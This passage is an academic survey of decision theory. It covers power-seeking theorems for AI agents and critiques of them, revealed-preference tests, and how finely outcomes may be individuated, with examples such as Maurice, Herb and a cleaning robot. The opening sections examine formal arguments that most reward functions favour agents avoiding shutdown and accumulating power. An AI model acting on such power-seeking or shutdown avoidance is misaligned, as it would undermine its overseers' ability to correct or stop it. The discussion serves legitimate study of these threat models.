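The theorems extend this to any environment in which the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, subject to some conditions on which states can be reached. They hold for the permutations of every reward function and every distribution. Many environments lack the exact symmetry that the results for all discount rates require, but a result for agents that maximise average reward applies more widely. In Pac-Man, a player who moves into a ghost is stuck on a single "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can end up in thousands of situations. Most reward functions on the states of the game therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's actual score.

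"Most" at first meant at least half. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised this to at least three-quarters for a small environment where the agent can settle in three places besides shutdown, because the reward for shutdown can be swapped with the reward for each of the three. They suggest that in Pac-Man, dying immediately is best under perhaps only one in a million state-based reward functions.

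These results concern optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to carry over to trained systems. They also conjectured that optimal agents that care enough about the future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they proved neither claim. They noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some permutations are much more likely than others in practice.

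### What a count of goals predicts about one agent

The philosopher David Thorstad regards this last difficulty as fundamental. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raised five challenges to theorems of this type, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) develops three against Turner and colleagues' results. An agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. For example, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but barely changes the chance that a reasonably brought-up person commits one.

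So the count gives a probability only if we have reason to think that the process that produced the agent's goals was about as likely to produce their permutations. Thorstad doubts this for intelligent systems that can learn values from reasonably good, if imperfect, training. Whether Thorstad is right is an empirical question about training, and the theorems provide no evidence either way.

Another of Thorstad's objections concerns how we count states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can wander through but never leave, each corresponding to something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has eight states and the room has two, Dreamland contains the best state in eight of every ten permutations. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to enter it, and we could make AI systems safe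 by offering them Dreamland. One could accept this conclusion, in which case the danger is easy to fix, or reply that a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same. That reply seems right, but then we can infer little from the number of states until we know which differences between them an agent might care about. The statistical prediction therefore depends on how we individuate outcomes, the same issue that made the bare theory empty.

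Thorstad also distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what the agent will do. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but those goals include fairness and other people's welfare, so Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that even the claim about usefulness is incomplete without an account of what it means to promote a goal, such as making its achievement more probable.

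The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random and does find some biases, including one towards choices that leave more options open. But as Thorstad reports, Gallow argues that disempowering humans might not keep options open, since the agent would have fewer other agents to interact with.

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends part of the original idea without assuming that rewards add up over time. To represent ignorance of an agent's goals, Tarsney requires a distribution that treats every permutation of a utility function as equally likely and rules out no utility function in advance. In this setting, power is a convergent instrumental goal. But power does not rank all of an agent's options, so in many situations knowing that agents tend to seek it does not help predict what they will do.

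Suppose there are five outcomes, A to E. Option X lets the agent choose A or B for certain. Option Y lets it choose A, B, C or D, but it has only a 30 percent chance of getting its choice and otherwise gets E. If agents typically love one outcome and are indifferent among the rest, Y is better when the loved outcome is C, D or E, and X is better when it is A or B. If agents typically hate one outcome and are indifferent among the rest, X is better when the hated outcome is E, and otherwise the options tie. So even if each outcome is equally likely to be the one loved or hated, the first pattern favours Y and the second favours X. To predict the choice, we would need to know something about how strongly agents tend to feel about the outcomes.

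The difficulty shrinks when one option would give the agent nearly absolute power. An agent that is almost certain to get any outcome it chooses can do almost as well as possible, whatever its utility function is. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive for systems that have a good chance of attaining such power than for those making ordinary choices.

### Where the constraints come from

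The restrictions in this section exclude behaviour, but they do not come from the axioms. Bales regards this as a necessary drawback of making the theory informative. People had hoped to predict advanced AI from minimal assumptions, but they first need substantial knowledge of the systems.

Bales mentions two possible sources of such knowledge. If future systems develop from present techniques, research on present systems may show what sort of utilities would describe them. There may also be more abstract reasons to expect fairly simple utility functions, for instance that they take less computation. But once we have this knowledge, we may be able to make most predictions without expected utility theory. If we know that the agent in the two-state world likes A better and is good at getting what it likes, we can already predict that it will go to A. The theory adds more when the agent has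 to choose between a better outcome and a more likely one.

### Catching a random chooser

A constraint can sound strict and still rule out very little. Economists met this problem when studying revealed preference, where they ask whether some utility function fits a person's purchases. If someone buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable, economists take this as evidence that the person likes the first at least as much as the second.

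In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases fits a utility function on which more is better if and only if the list contains no cycles. A cycle is a chain of bundles in which the person bought each one when they could have afforded the next, and bought the last when the first was strictly cheaper. If the utility function didn't have to treat more as better, a constant function would fit every list.

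Afriat's theorem also shows that some constraints rule out no further behaviour. Any purchases that pass the test fit a utility function that is continuous and concave, which roughly means that it has no jumps and that returns to extra goods diminish. Assuming diminishing returns had drastic consequences for the agent refusing small bets, but it excludes nothing more in data of this sort. A constraint's strength therefore depends partly on which choices we observe.

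Suppose a shopper has 12 coins to spend on two goods on each of two days. On the first day good x costs 2 coins and good y costs 1, so the shopper can buy any amounts that satisfy 2x + y = 12. On the second day the prices are reversed, so the amounts must satisfy x + 2y = 12. A shopper who buys 5 of x and 2 of y on the first day, and 2 of x and 5 of y on the second, fails the test. On each day the other day's bundle would have cost only 9 coins, so each purchase reveals a strict preference for the bundle bought over the other.

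A shopper with no preferences can be modeled as picking a point on each budget line uniformly at random. The two lines cross at x = 4, y = 4. The first day's bundle is affordable on the second day only if it contains at least 4 units of x. Since the amount of x can range from 0 to 6, the probability of this is 2/6, or 1/3. By symmetry, the second day's bundle is affordable on the first day with the same probability. The shopper fails the test only if both happen, which has a probability of 1/9.

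Passing is therefore weak evidence that a shopper maximises a utility function. If half of all shoppers do and the other half choose at random, the probability that someone who passes is a maximiser is 1/(1 + 8/9), or about 53 percent, up from 50 percent before the test. With ten separate pairs of budgets like this one, a random shopper would fail at least once about 69 percent of the time. No one could fail a test using two budgets with the same prices and different incomes, because the budget lines do not cross.

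Stephen Bronars proposed this kind of comparison with random choosers in 1987. The result depends on what we mean by random and on the prices. If the shopper can buy only whole units and is equally likely to pick each combination on the budget line, the chance of failing the test rises from 1/9 to 8/49, or about 16 percent. For the original shopper, when one good costs a times as much as the other and the prices then swap, the probability is 1/(a + 1)². More extreme prices make the test weaker because less of each budget line is affordable at the other prices.

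### From pass rates to restrictiveness

Reinhard Selten combined power and success in a single index, the share of people whose behaviour fits a theory minus the share of all possible behaviour that would have fitted it. If 95 percent of real shoppers pass the two-day test, and 89 percent of possible behaviour would pass, the index is 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. Expected utility theory with unrestricted utilities over whole histories always scores 1 − 1 = 0, because it fits all possible behaviour.

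Selten's 1991 measure of how much a theory rules out counts only the data that the theory explains perfectly. Annie Liang points out in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) that two theories can therefore get the same score even if one comes close to fitting almost any data and the other doesn't. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020), Fudenberg, Gao and Liang instead generate random hypothetical data, subject to basic restrictions such as that people prefer more money to less, and measure how closely a theory can fit each data set. A theory that fits almost all of them well is not restrictive.

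Suppose one theory predicts that an agent picks the first option with frequency 1/2 in each of two problems, and another predicts only that the two frequencies are equal. If we draw the frequencies at random between 0 and 1, neither theory will ever fit perfectly, so counting perfect fits cannot distinguish them. But the average squared distance from the frequencies to the closest prediction is 1/6 for the first theory and 1/12 for the second. On a scale where the first theory scores 1 and a theory that can fit anything scores 0, the second scores 1/2.

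Fudenberg and colleagues pair restrictiveness with completeness, a measure of how much of the predictable variation in real data a theory captures. A good theory should do well on both, but Liang finds that the two tend to trade off. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) extends restrictiveness to procedures for making predictions, including workflows built on language models. When applied to choices between lotteries, economic models and these workflows had similar completeness but differed substantially in restrictiveness, so accuracy alone would not have shown which of them could also have fit the opposite results.

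Expected utility theory does fairly well on such measures once the states and payoffs are fixed. In 2020 the economists Pathikrit Basu and Federico Echenique asked how many choices a person can make before some pattern of answers must contradict a theory. For expected utility, this number grows only in proportion to the number of states. For a rival theory, in which people consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the one that is worst for it, the number is infinite with three or more states.

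### Adding axioms that can fail

Each of these measures assumes that the analyst and the agent see the same states and outcomes. To avoid that assumption, Blume and colleagues start from the language in which people describe their choices. The agent chooses between simple programs of the form "if this is true, do a, otherwise do b", and its preferences between programs determine which states and outcomes to attribute to it.

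In a 1982 experiment by Barbara McNeil and others on treatments for lung cancer, some people read that 90 of 100 patients live through surgery and 34 are alive after five years, while all 100 live through radiation therapy and 22 are alive after five years. Others read the same figures as deaths, with 10 patients dying during surgery and 66 dead by five years, compared with none dying during radiation and 78 dead by five years. Of those who read about survival, 18 percent chose radiation, compared with 44 percent of those who read about deaths.

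In the usual setup, anyone whose choice depends on how the options are worded has violated the theory. Blume and colleagues treat "90 live" and "10 die" as separate statements that a person may not recognise as equivalent. Someone who misses the equivalence can choose surgery under one description and radiation under the other and still maximise expected utility.

This flexibility has limits. Blume and colleagues allow a person to have no preference between some options, but they keep a condition called cancellation. Its basic form applies to two lists that contain the same options in different orders. If the person likes each option in the first list, except perhaps the last, at least as much as the option in the same position in the second, then they must like the second list's last option at least as much as the first list's. This condition rules out cyclic preferences, and a stronger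 version, which compares the lists state by state, takes the place of the independence axiom.

One proposal for this framework is to "add rejectable axioms to generate sharper predictions". One such axiom is that people treat "90 live" and "10 die" as the same fact. It predicts that the wording will make no difference, so the gap between 18 and 44 percent counts against it. An analyst can then drop that axiom and keep cancellation.

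## Whether a theory that nothing violates can be a norm

A theory that fits every possible behaviour is useless for prediction. As a norm it seems to have a worse problem, since there is little point in telling people that they ought to do something they cannot fail to do. The argument is short:

1. A norm for conduct has to rule out some possible conduct.
2. If we may divide outcomes as finely as we like and give them any utilities, expected utility theory rules out no conduct.
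3. So expected utility theory, without further constraints, is not a norm for conduct.

The first premise requires only that we can describe a violation of the norm, even if none ever occurs. A chess program that never makes an illegal move is still subject to the rules of chess, because we can say what an illegal move would be. We can't describe anything that would violate the bare theory. The second premise follows from the construction that gives a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does.

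Philosophers have mostly discussed this argument using transitivity, the simplest of the axioms. Some reply by limiting how finely we may divide outcomes. Others accept the conclusion but hold that the theory is a norm for something other than conduct.

### Maurice and Herb

The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between home and mountaineering, Maurice goes mountaineering because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. He sees choosing Rome over mountaineering as cultured, not cowardly.

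These preferences form a cycle, yet Maurice seems reasonable. We can remove the cycle by splitting "home" into two outcomes, depending on whether staying there is cowardly. If home without cowardice has a utility of 3, Rome 2, mountaineering 1 and home with cowardice 0, Maurice always picks the option with the higher utility.

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, compares Maurice with an investor called Herb, who only wants a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", the same four utilities fit Herb. They would fit anyone with a three-way cycle, so if we may always split outcomes like this, transitivity never counts against a choice.

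### Preferences that nobody can act on

James Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996) asks what "utility" would have to mean for decision theory to be a theory of practical rationality. Dreier is a constructivist, meaning he thinks utilities only summarise preferences. On this view, "maximise expected utility" is misleading as advice because it sounds like "maximise profit", and profit is something a firm can measure and fail to maximise. Maurice can't look up his utilities to find out what to prefer, because they depend on what he prefers, so the advice can only mean that his preferences should be coherent.

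Maurice's behaviour won't show whether they do. As Thoma explains, if we divide outcomes so finely that none ever occurs twice, an agent's choices cannot reveal a preference cycle. Maurice can choose "home when the alternative is Rome" only when the alternative is Rome, so he can never choose between that outcome and mountaineering.

Dreier's solution is to also count preferences of this second kind, which he calls non-practical. Maurice can't act on them, but he can imagine staying at home without cowardice and ask whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. If he would, his preferences may be transitive after all. If he had never noticed the cycle, or had noticed it but didn't care about the difference between the two ways of staying at home, Dreier would call his preferences irrational.

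This gives transitivity some content. Maurice's four outcomes form six pairs, and he can act on his preferences in only three of them: home without cowardice against Rome, Rome against mountaineering, and mountaineering against home with cowardice. His preference in each of the other three pairs could go either way, which makes eight combinations if we ignore ties. Only one of these is transitive, so the axiom excludes the other seven, although it excludes none of his possible choices.

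Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects that reasonable people can fail the test. Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Nothing suggests that she, like Maurice, would prefer "home when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering. Splitting Rome instead of home can meet the objection, since Rome is the option that changes for her. But Mamou points out that an agent may then have to check a great many imaginary comparisons before it counts as rational, and the test doesn't specify which of them matter.

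Filipović objects that Herb can pass. We need only suppose that he would also prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, and so on for the other imaginary pairs. The extra preferences don't make his investing look any more sensible.

How much this matters depends on what Herb wants. If he cares only about returns, then the outcomes are returns, and no single set of beliefs can make each of the three shares a better bet than the next, in a circle. Herb is then violating expected utility theory, and splitting "Fiat" in two misdescribes his goal. If he also wants to avoid holding Fiat after turning down Volkswagen, the split is accurate, and he is choosing well given a very odd desire. In another version, Herb expects Fiat to do worse than Volkswagen because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War, but he considers this only when comparing those two. The problem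 then is that his beliefs about Fiat change with the question.

### Differences that justify a preference

Broome instead limits how finely we can divide outcomes. He counts two outcomes as distinct if and only if they differ in a way that could justify a preference between them, and he calls such a difference a justifier. Alternatively, we can divide outcomes as finely as we like but require the agent to be indifferent between any two that no justifier separates.

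Either rule makes it possible to violate transitivity. If cowardice is not a justifier, the two ways of staying at home must have the same utility, which must be higher than Rome's and lower than mountaineering's. But Maurice also prefers Rome to mountaineering, so no such number exists. His preferences are then irrational, though they would be fine if cowardice were a justifier.

The axioms don't determine when two outcomes count as different. Broome ties justifiers to goodness. If refusing the mountains really is cowardly, then staying at home is worse when Maurice has refused them. But Filipović changes the example so that Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after turning down a trip to see them. If feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of Fiat wouldn't also make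 his outcomes different. If it doesn't, Maurice has to ignore something that matters to him. The reasoning also seems circular, because we need to know whether the outcome's value has changed to tell whether the preference is rational, and whether the preference is rational to tell whether the value has changed.

So Broome's rule brings in substantive judgements about what is worth caring about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that one limitation of expected utility theory is that it doesn't explain how to reason about preferences, and they suggest theories of argumentation and of duties as alternatives. One could also read the theory as being about which outcomes are better rather than what anyone prefers. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Decision Theory and Rationality*, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez holds that this reading allows the theory to assess choices but not to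 guide them, because people can't use the betterness relation in their practical reasoning.

### Whether a Humean can accept the rule

David Hume held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes extreme Humeans, who think that preferences are never irrational, from moderate Humeans, who think that only certain combinations of preferences are. Decision theory is supposed to identify those combinations.

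Broome argues that the moderate Humean position is unstable. If outcomes may be split without limit, any pattern of choices is acceptable, which is close to what the extreme Humean believes. A rule that requires indifference prevents this, but it rules out a particular preference, which no Humean can allow. The moderate must therefore "either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

Mamou replies that decision theory takes a description of the problem as given and assumes that it includes everything the agent cares about. In a textbook example about betting on the colour of a ball, the outcomes are sums of money because we assume that nobody cares about the colour for its own sake. Likewise, if Maurice cares about cowardice, the description with four outcomes is right and he is consistent. Otherwise, the description with three is right and he is inconsistent. He can't claim that both are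 complete. Choosing the description is a task for a separate theory, which Mamou hopes someone will develop. A Humean can apply the axioms to whatever description that theory supplies.

Filipović doubts that this helps much. If the agent's own interests determine what the description includes, Herb can say that the pairing of the shares matters to him, and anyone else with cyclic preferences can make a similar claim. If something else determines it, we again need a theory of what people may care about.

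A Humean can avoid this problem, but only by treating concerns as something more than patterns of preference. Thoma describes a rule by Philip Pettit on which two outcomes differ if and only if they differ in some quality the agent cares about, where caring is not defined by preferences between outcomes. The rule requires that there be a fact about whether Maurice cares about avoiding cowardice, so he can't invent that concern afterwards to excuse a cycle in his preferences, but it doesn't require anyone to judge whether the concern is worthy. Constructivists find this harder to accept, because they want to start from preferences alone.

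### Putting the risk into the outcomes

The philosopher Jean Hampton argued in the 1990s that expected utility theory is less neutral about people's ends than its defenders suppose. Someone may care about how risky a gamble is as well as about its prizes. If only the prizes count as outcomes, the axioms forbid this concern. If the risk counts as part of each prize, a prize can no longer be separated from its gamble, yet the axioms compare gambles that share prizes.

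The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related problem in Savage's version of the theory, which requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so "lemonade in hot weather" has to be a separate outcome. The agent must then rank an act that yields lemonade in hot weather if the weather is cold. The more detail outcomes include, the more of these impossible acts there are. Dreier doesn't think this matters much. Richard Jeffrey's version avoids the problem, but its axioms do not determine a unique set of credences.

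Lara Buchak objects to redescription because she thinks people can reasonably care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as its worst result or the spread of its prizes. These features do not belong to any single outcome. Her risk-weighted theory keeps the outcomes as they are and changes the rule for combining their utilities. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each successive increase in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much and r is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk.

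Buchak's theory can reproduce the Allais preferences with ordinary sums of money as outcomes. Let r(p) = p², and let nothing, 1 million and 5 million have utilities of 0, 10 and 15. The sure million is worth 10. The gamble with a 99 percent chance of at least 1 million, including a 10 percent chance of 5 million, is worth 10 × 0.99² + 5 × 0.1², or about 9.85. In the second choice, an 11 percent chance of 1 million is worth about 0.12 and a 10 percent chance of 5 million is worth 0.15. The agent therefore takes the sure million in the first choice and the 10 percent chance of 5 million in the second, as many people do. The theory can still be violated, because with this r, no utilities that rise with money would lead an agent to take the gamble in the first choice and the 11 percent chance of 1 million in the second.

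*Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) repeats the worry that, under any such departure, the agent's preferences no longer match its estimates of what the options are worth. In the example, the agent turns down a gamble with an ordinary expected utility of 10.4, compared with 10 for the sure million.

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, judge redescriptions case by case. One of their cases is Amartya Sen's polite guest, who takes the medium slice of cake when there are three but the small one when only the small and medium slices are left. This violates a condition even more basic than transitivity, that an option chosen from a larger set should still be chosen from a smaller set that contains it. If we redescribe the slices as "largest" and "next to largest", the guest always takes the next to largest. But then neither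 set of options contains the other, so the condition holds only because it no longer applies to anything.

Baccelli and Mongin ask whether a redescription still works once we develop it into a proper theory. For the Allais choices, they try theories of regret and disappointment and find that these can preserve the independence axiom or reproduce the choices, but not both.

Redescription works better on a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an urn holds 300 balls, of which 100 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet £1,000 on red than on green, but would rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". The first preference requires a higher credence in red than in green, and the second requires the reverse.

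Suppose we treat the contents of the urn as the unknown state and the resulting chance of winning as the outcome. For simplicity, suppose also that the other 200 balls are either all green or all blue, with equal probability, and that the utility of a chance is its square root. A bet on red gives a chance of 1/3 either way, worth about 0.58. A bet on green gives a chance of 2/3 or 0, worth about 0.41 on average. A bet on "green or blue" is worth about 0.82, and one on "red or blue" about 0.79. Both common preferences now maximise expected utility. The redescription also constrains the agent's bets on other urns, because the same square-root function has to fit them.

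### A rule about goals, beliefs and choices together

Schwarz thinks expected utility theory ought to fit any behaviour. In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, he points out that for any behaviour we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way, and behaving that way is surely a good means to that goal. He regards much of the dispute as verbal. Economists define utility over material goods because they want to predict what people will buy, while philosophers let it cover everything an agent ultimately cares about because they want a general account of how to pursue goals given some information.

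This reply exposes a gap in the original argument. Any act could be one that somebody had promised to do, but people can still break their promises. Similarly, every act could be best for some agent without being best for the agent who performs it. The walker who expects rain makes a mistake by leaving the umbrella at home, even though somebody else could rationally leave it. The theory rules out some combinations of goals, beliefs and choices, and it appears empty only if we can adjust the goals or beliefs after seeing the choice.

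The same applies to plans. Suppose a program's stored comparisons rank the first of three plans above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. The program carries out only one plan, so its behaviour never shows the cycle, but anyone who can read the stored comparisons will find it.

This defence requires goals to compare with the behaviour. If preferences are nothing more than choices, we have nothing to compare the choices with, and the original argument holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that most philosophers and decision theorists instead take preferences to be judgements that explain choices.

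Schwarz also rejects Broome's limit on outcomes. Suppose rationality requires indifference between two outcomes, and an agent pays to get one instead of the other. On Broome's rule, the two have the same utility, so the agent has failed to maximise expected utility. Schwarz would say that the agent did what it should have done given its desire, but that the desire is irrational. Schwarz reports that Richard Pettigrew has restated Buchak's theory in a similar way, keeping the expected utility rule and putting the restrictions on the utility function.

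### Who fixes a machine's outcomes

For a machine, it matters a good deal whether we blame the choice or the goal, because different people may be responsible for each.

Suppose the cleaning robot can mop one room a night, and its menu lists only dirty rooms. It mops the kitchen when offered the kitchen or the hall, the hall when offered the hall or the study, and the study when offered the study or the kitchen.

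The designer's reward function assigns one number to each room. No three numbers fit the robot's choices, so the robot has made at least one mistake if the outcomes are the ones the designer listed.

The user knows that dust from a dirty study settles on a freshly mopped kitchen floor, so mopping the kitchen is pointless until someone has cleaned the study. The user values a kitchen that stays clean at 3, a clean hall at 2, a clean study at 1 and a kitchen that is dusty again by morning at 0. Judged by these outcomes, the robot chose correctly every night, and the fault is in the designer's reward function, which leaves out the effect of the dust.

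A third possibility is to use the distinctions that the robot itself draws. Suppose it is programmed to mop whichever room comes first on the menu, and the rooms happened to come in the order given above. The robot then represents nothing about dust and got the user's preferred result by luck. If we infer its goals from its choices, we will conclude that it wants to mop the first room listed and always succeeds, so it can't violate this standard. A robot that stores an estimate of each room's value, however, can fail by its own standard, for instance if it stops searching before it reaches the option with the highest estimate.

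Making the robot coherent by the designer's list could leave the user worse off. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a coarse outcome is the average value of its finer versions, weighted by their probabilities. If the study is dirty half the time when the kitchen is on the menu, "kitchen mopped" is worth 1.5. A robot that uses this number ranks the hall first, the kitchen second and the study third, with no cycle. Over the three menus, its choices are worth 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 to the user, while those of the robot with the cycle are worth 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

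A coarse list can be reasonable, since nobody can list everything that might matter. Thoma reports James Joyce's view that using a simplified description is rational to the extent that the agent has good reason to believe the full one would lead to the same choice. The designer had no such reason, because the dust changes which room is best on two of the three menus.

An evaluator therefore has to decide whose outcomes to use before looking at what the machine did. Mamou makes this point about people, arguing that if we settle the description while judging the decision, we can always blame the description. Taking the outcomes from the user doesn't help if we infer them only from the user's behaviour. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), AI researchers largely assume that values can be inferred this way, but a person's choices fit as many sets of outcomes and utilities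 as a robot's do.

Once someone has fixed the outcomes, the machine can violate the standard, but this doesn't show that the standard is good, since a robot can also break the rule "Always mop the first room on the menu." Filipović would keep the outcomes coarse, so that home is the same outcome whatever Maurice turned down to stay there, and give up transitivity as a universal requirement. Maurice could then reasonably take the first acceptable holiday he is offered. Broome keeps transitivity and divides the outcomes where there is a justifier. Filipović adds that sure-loss arguments cannot decide between the two views, because those arguments already assume outcomes that people can trade. Both views give a norm that someone could violate, so choosing between them takes some other argument about what rationality requires.

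## Whether describing an agent this way assumes that it is rational

To say that a machine chose badly given its own goals and beliefs, we need to know what they are, and we usually infer them from what it does. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody can do this without assuming that the agent is largely rational. If he is right, we could never discover an agent whose choices bear no sensible relation to its beliefs and desires, because we would have no grounds for ascribing those beliefs and desires to it. Others treat credences and utilities as a modelling language whose rules we can loosen until it fits an agent that reasons badly.

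### Rationality as a condition of having beliefs

Suppose a man looks at a dark sky and picks up an umbrella. Presumably he expects rain and wants to stay dry. But his behaviour would also fit a man who wants to get wet and believes that umbrellas attract rain, or one who wants to get wet, knows that umbrellas keep people dry, and does the opposite of what he thinks best. We rule out the first alternative by assuming that people's beliefs suit their evidence, a principle the philosopher David Lewis called charity. We rule out the second by assuming that people's acts suit their beliefs and desires, which he called rationalisation.

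Davidson introduced the term "radical interpretation" in 1973 for inferring an agent's attitudes from its actions. As Thoma recounts, Lewis then showed that expected utility theory captures the constraints Davidson had in mind. Frank Ramsey had already used the theory in 1926 to infer people's degrees of belief from their choices.

This position, called interpretationism, holds that an agent must be mostly rational to have beliefs and desires at all, but it allows for mistakes. A man who forgets his umbrella today can still want to stay dry, because on most days he acts like someone who does. If he never did anything to avoid the rain, though, nothing would justify ascribing that desire to him.

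Daniel Dennett's version is easier to apply to machines. He holds that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them lets us predict its behaviour efficiently, accurately and robustly. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) explains the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Some groups of cells form a "glider", a shape that travels across the grid. We can predict where the glider will be without tracking every cell, so Dennett counts it as a real pattern.

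Like the requirement that utility functions be simple, Dennett's test excludes an agent that follows a huge table of random actions. Ascribing desires to such an agent wouldn't make it any easier to predict, so by this test it has none.

An agent can be predictable without being rational. If a program scores every option and always picks the one with the second-highest score, we can predict its choices perfectly from the scores. An interpretationist will probably deny that the scores represent the program's desires and say that it wants the second-highest option. Someone who regards the theory as a modelling language can call the scores utilities and say that the program follows an unusual rule. Both descriptions give the same predictions, but only the second portrays the program as making mistakes.

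### What better-chosen utilities can't fix

Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, treats the theory as a model that should identify robust patterns and need not get every detail right. Many supposed violations, including the Allais choices, disappear once utilities cover more than money. For example, a person who cares about fairness can maximise expected utility by tossing a coin to decide who gets a gift. People who care about risk or regret can also be maximising expected utility when they act on those concerns.

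Other failures can't be removed by assigning different utilities. Suppose someone offers you £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows logically from simpler facts that you're sure of, so the rules of probability require you to be confident of it. Most people would say nothing. We could explain their silence by supposing that they don't want £100, but they would gladly take the money if someone handed it to them. The mistake is in describing them as confident of the answer.

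Memory raises a similar difficulty. An ideal agent updates by conditionalising: after learning something, it adopts the credences it previously had on the supposition that this was true. It then remains certain of what it learned, so it would remember every dinner it had ever eaten. People also overlook options. A shopper who forgets to buy soap could have bought it and been better off by their own standards.

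Computers have these limits too. Schwarz calculates that a robot with opinions about just 50 logically independent propositions would have to store over a quadrillion probabilities, unless its designers made simplifying assumptions.

It can be hard to tell whether a choice is a mistake. Suppose someone pays £2 for a 1 percent chance of £100, which is worth £1 on average. According to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's psychological model of choice, people give too much weight to small probabilities. If this person gives the 1 percent chance a weight of 0.05, the ticket seems to be worth £5. Schwarz points out that if we infer credences from choices, these weights are the person's credences, and the person's mistake is that they don't match the known odds. But the person might enjoy playing the lottery, and then there may be no mistake. Some evidence suggests a real failure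 to match the odds. People's weights tend to be closer to the true probabilities when they have seen how often something happens than when they have only been told the number, and enjoyment of gambling wouldn't obviously explain that difference.

### Descriptions that assume less

On the least demanding description, an agent only behaves as if it maximised something. Light travelling from air into water takes the quickest path between two points, so we can describe it as maximising the negative of its travel time. This description predicts the angle at which the light bends, but nobody concludes from it that light is rational. Similarly, if one utility function fits a machine's choices across many situations, this shows that the choices have a pattern, but not that the machine has reasons for them or even any beliefs.

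A more ambitious approach is to keep the beliefs and desires but allow them to be incoherent. Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, proved a theorem for agents whose credences break the laws of probability and who often fail to maximise expected utility. The theorem applies only to outcomes and to bets with two possible results. Each prize includes the condition for winning it, as in "£100 and a strike", so that any effect the condition has on the prize's value is already counted.

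The proof adapts a method of Ramsey's:

1. Find a proposition that the agent treats like the toss of a fair coin. If the agent prefers one prize to another, but doesn't mind which of them comes with heads, its credence in heads must be 1/2.
2. Use the coin to compare differences in utility. If the agent would rather toss for A or D than for B or C, then U(A) + U(D) > U(B) + U(C), so the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between C and D. With enough of these comparisons, we can determine the utilities except for their scale and zero point.
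3. Use the utilities to find the credences. For a bet that pays a good prize if P is true and a bad one otherwise, the credence in P is

Cr(P) = (U(bet) − U(bad prize)) / (U(good prize) − U(bad prize))

If the agent values a bet on a strike at three-quarters of the way from the bad prize to the good one, its credence in a strike is 0.75.

The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences among these bets and outcomes are complete and transitive, that it never prefers a bet to the bet's best prize, and that the third step gives the same credence whatever the prizes are. The agent must also treat propositions alike if it believes they are equivalent. Elliott adds some technical conditions, such as having enough bets to compare, and assumes that the agent neither seeks nor avoids risk. Under these assumptions, exactly one credence function, and one utility function up to scale and zero point,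 represents the agent as maximising expected utility on these bets.

Elliott drops the requirement that the agent recognize logical consequences. In one of Elliott's examples, the agent has a credence of 0.75 in P but only 0.25 in "P or Q", as if it were fairly confident that there will be a strike but doubted that there will be a strike or a storm. The agent can also be less than certain of a logical truth. Its credences in a proposition and its negation must still add up to 1, but the theorem requires little else of them.

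Elliott considers it implausible that ordinary people's valuations of bets would imply the same credence whatever the prizes, and shows what happens without the axiom that requires this. Suppose a person assigns a value of 6 to a bet whose prize is worth 8 if it rains and 4 if it doesn't, and a value of 0.5 to a bet whose prize is worth 2 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The first valuation implies a credence in rain of 1/2, and the second a credence of 1/4. The person may have a precise credence between the two and apply it inconsistently, or may have no precise credence. Either way, we can still learn something about what the person believes from their choices.

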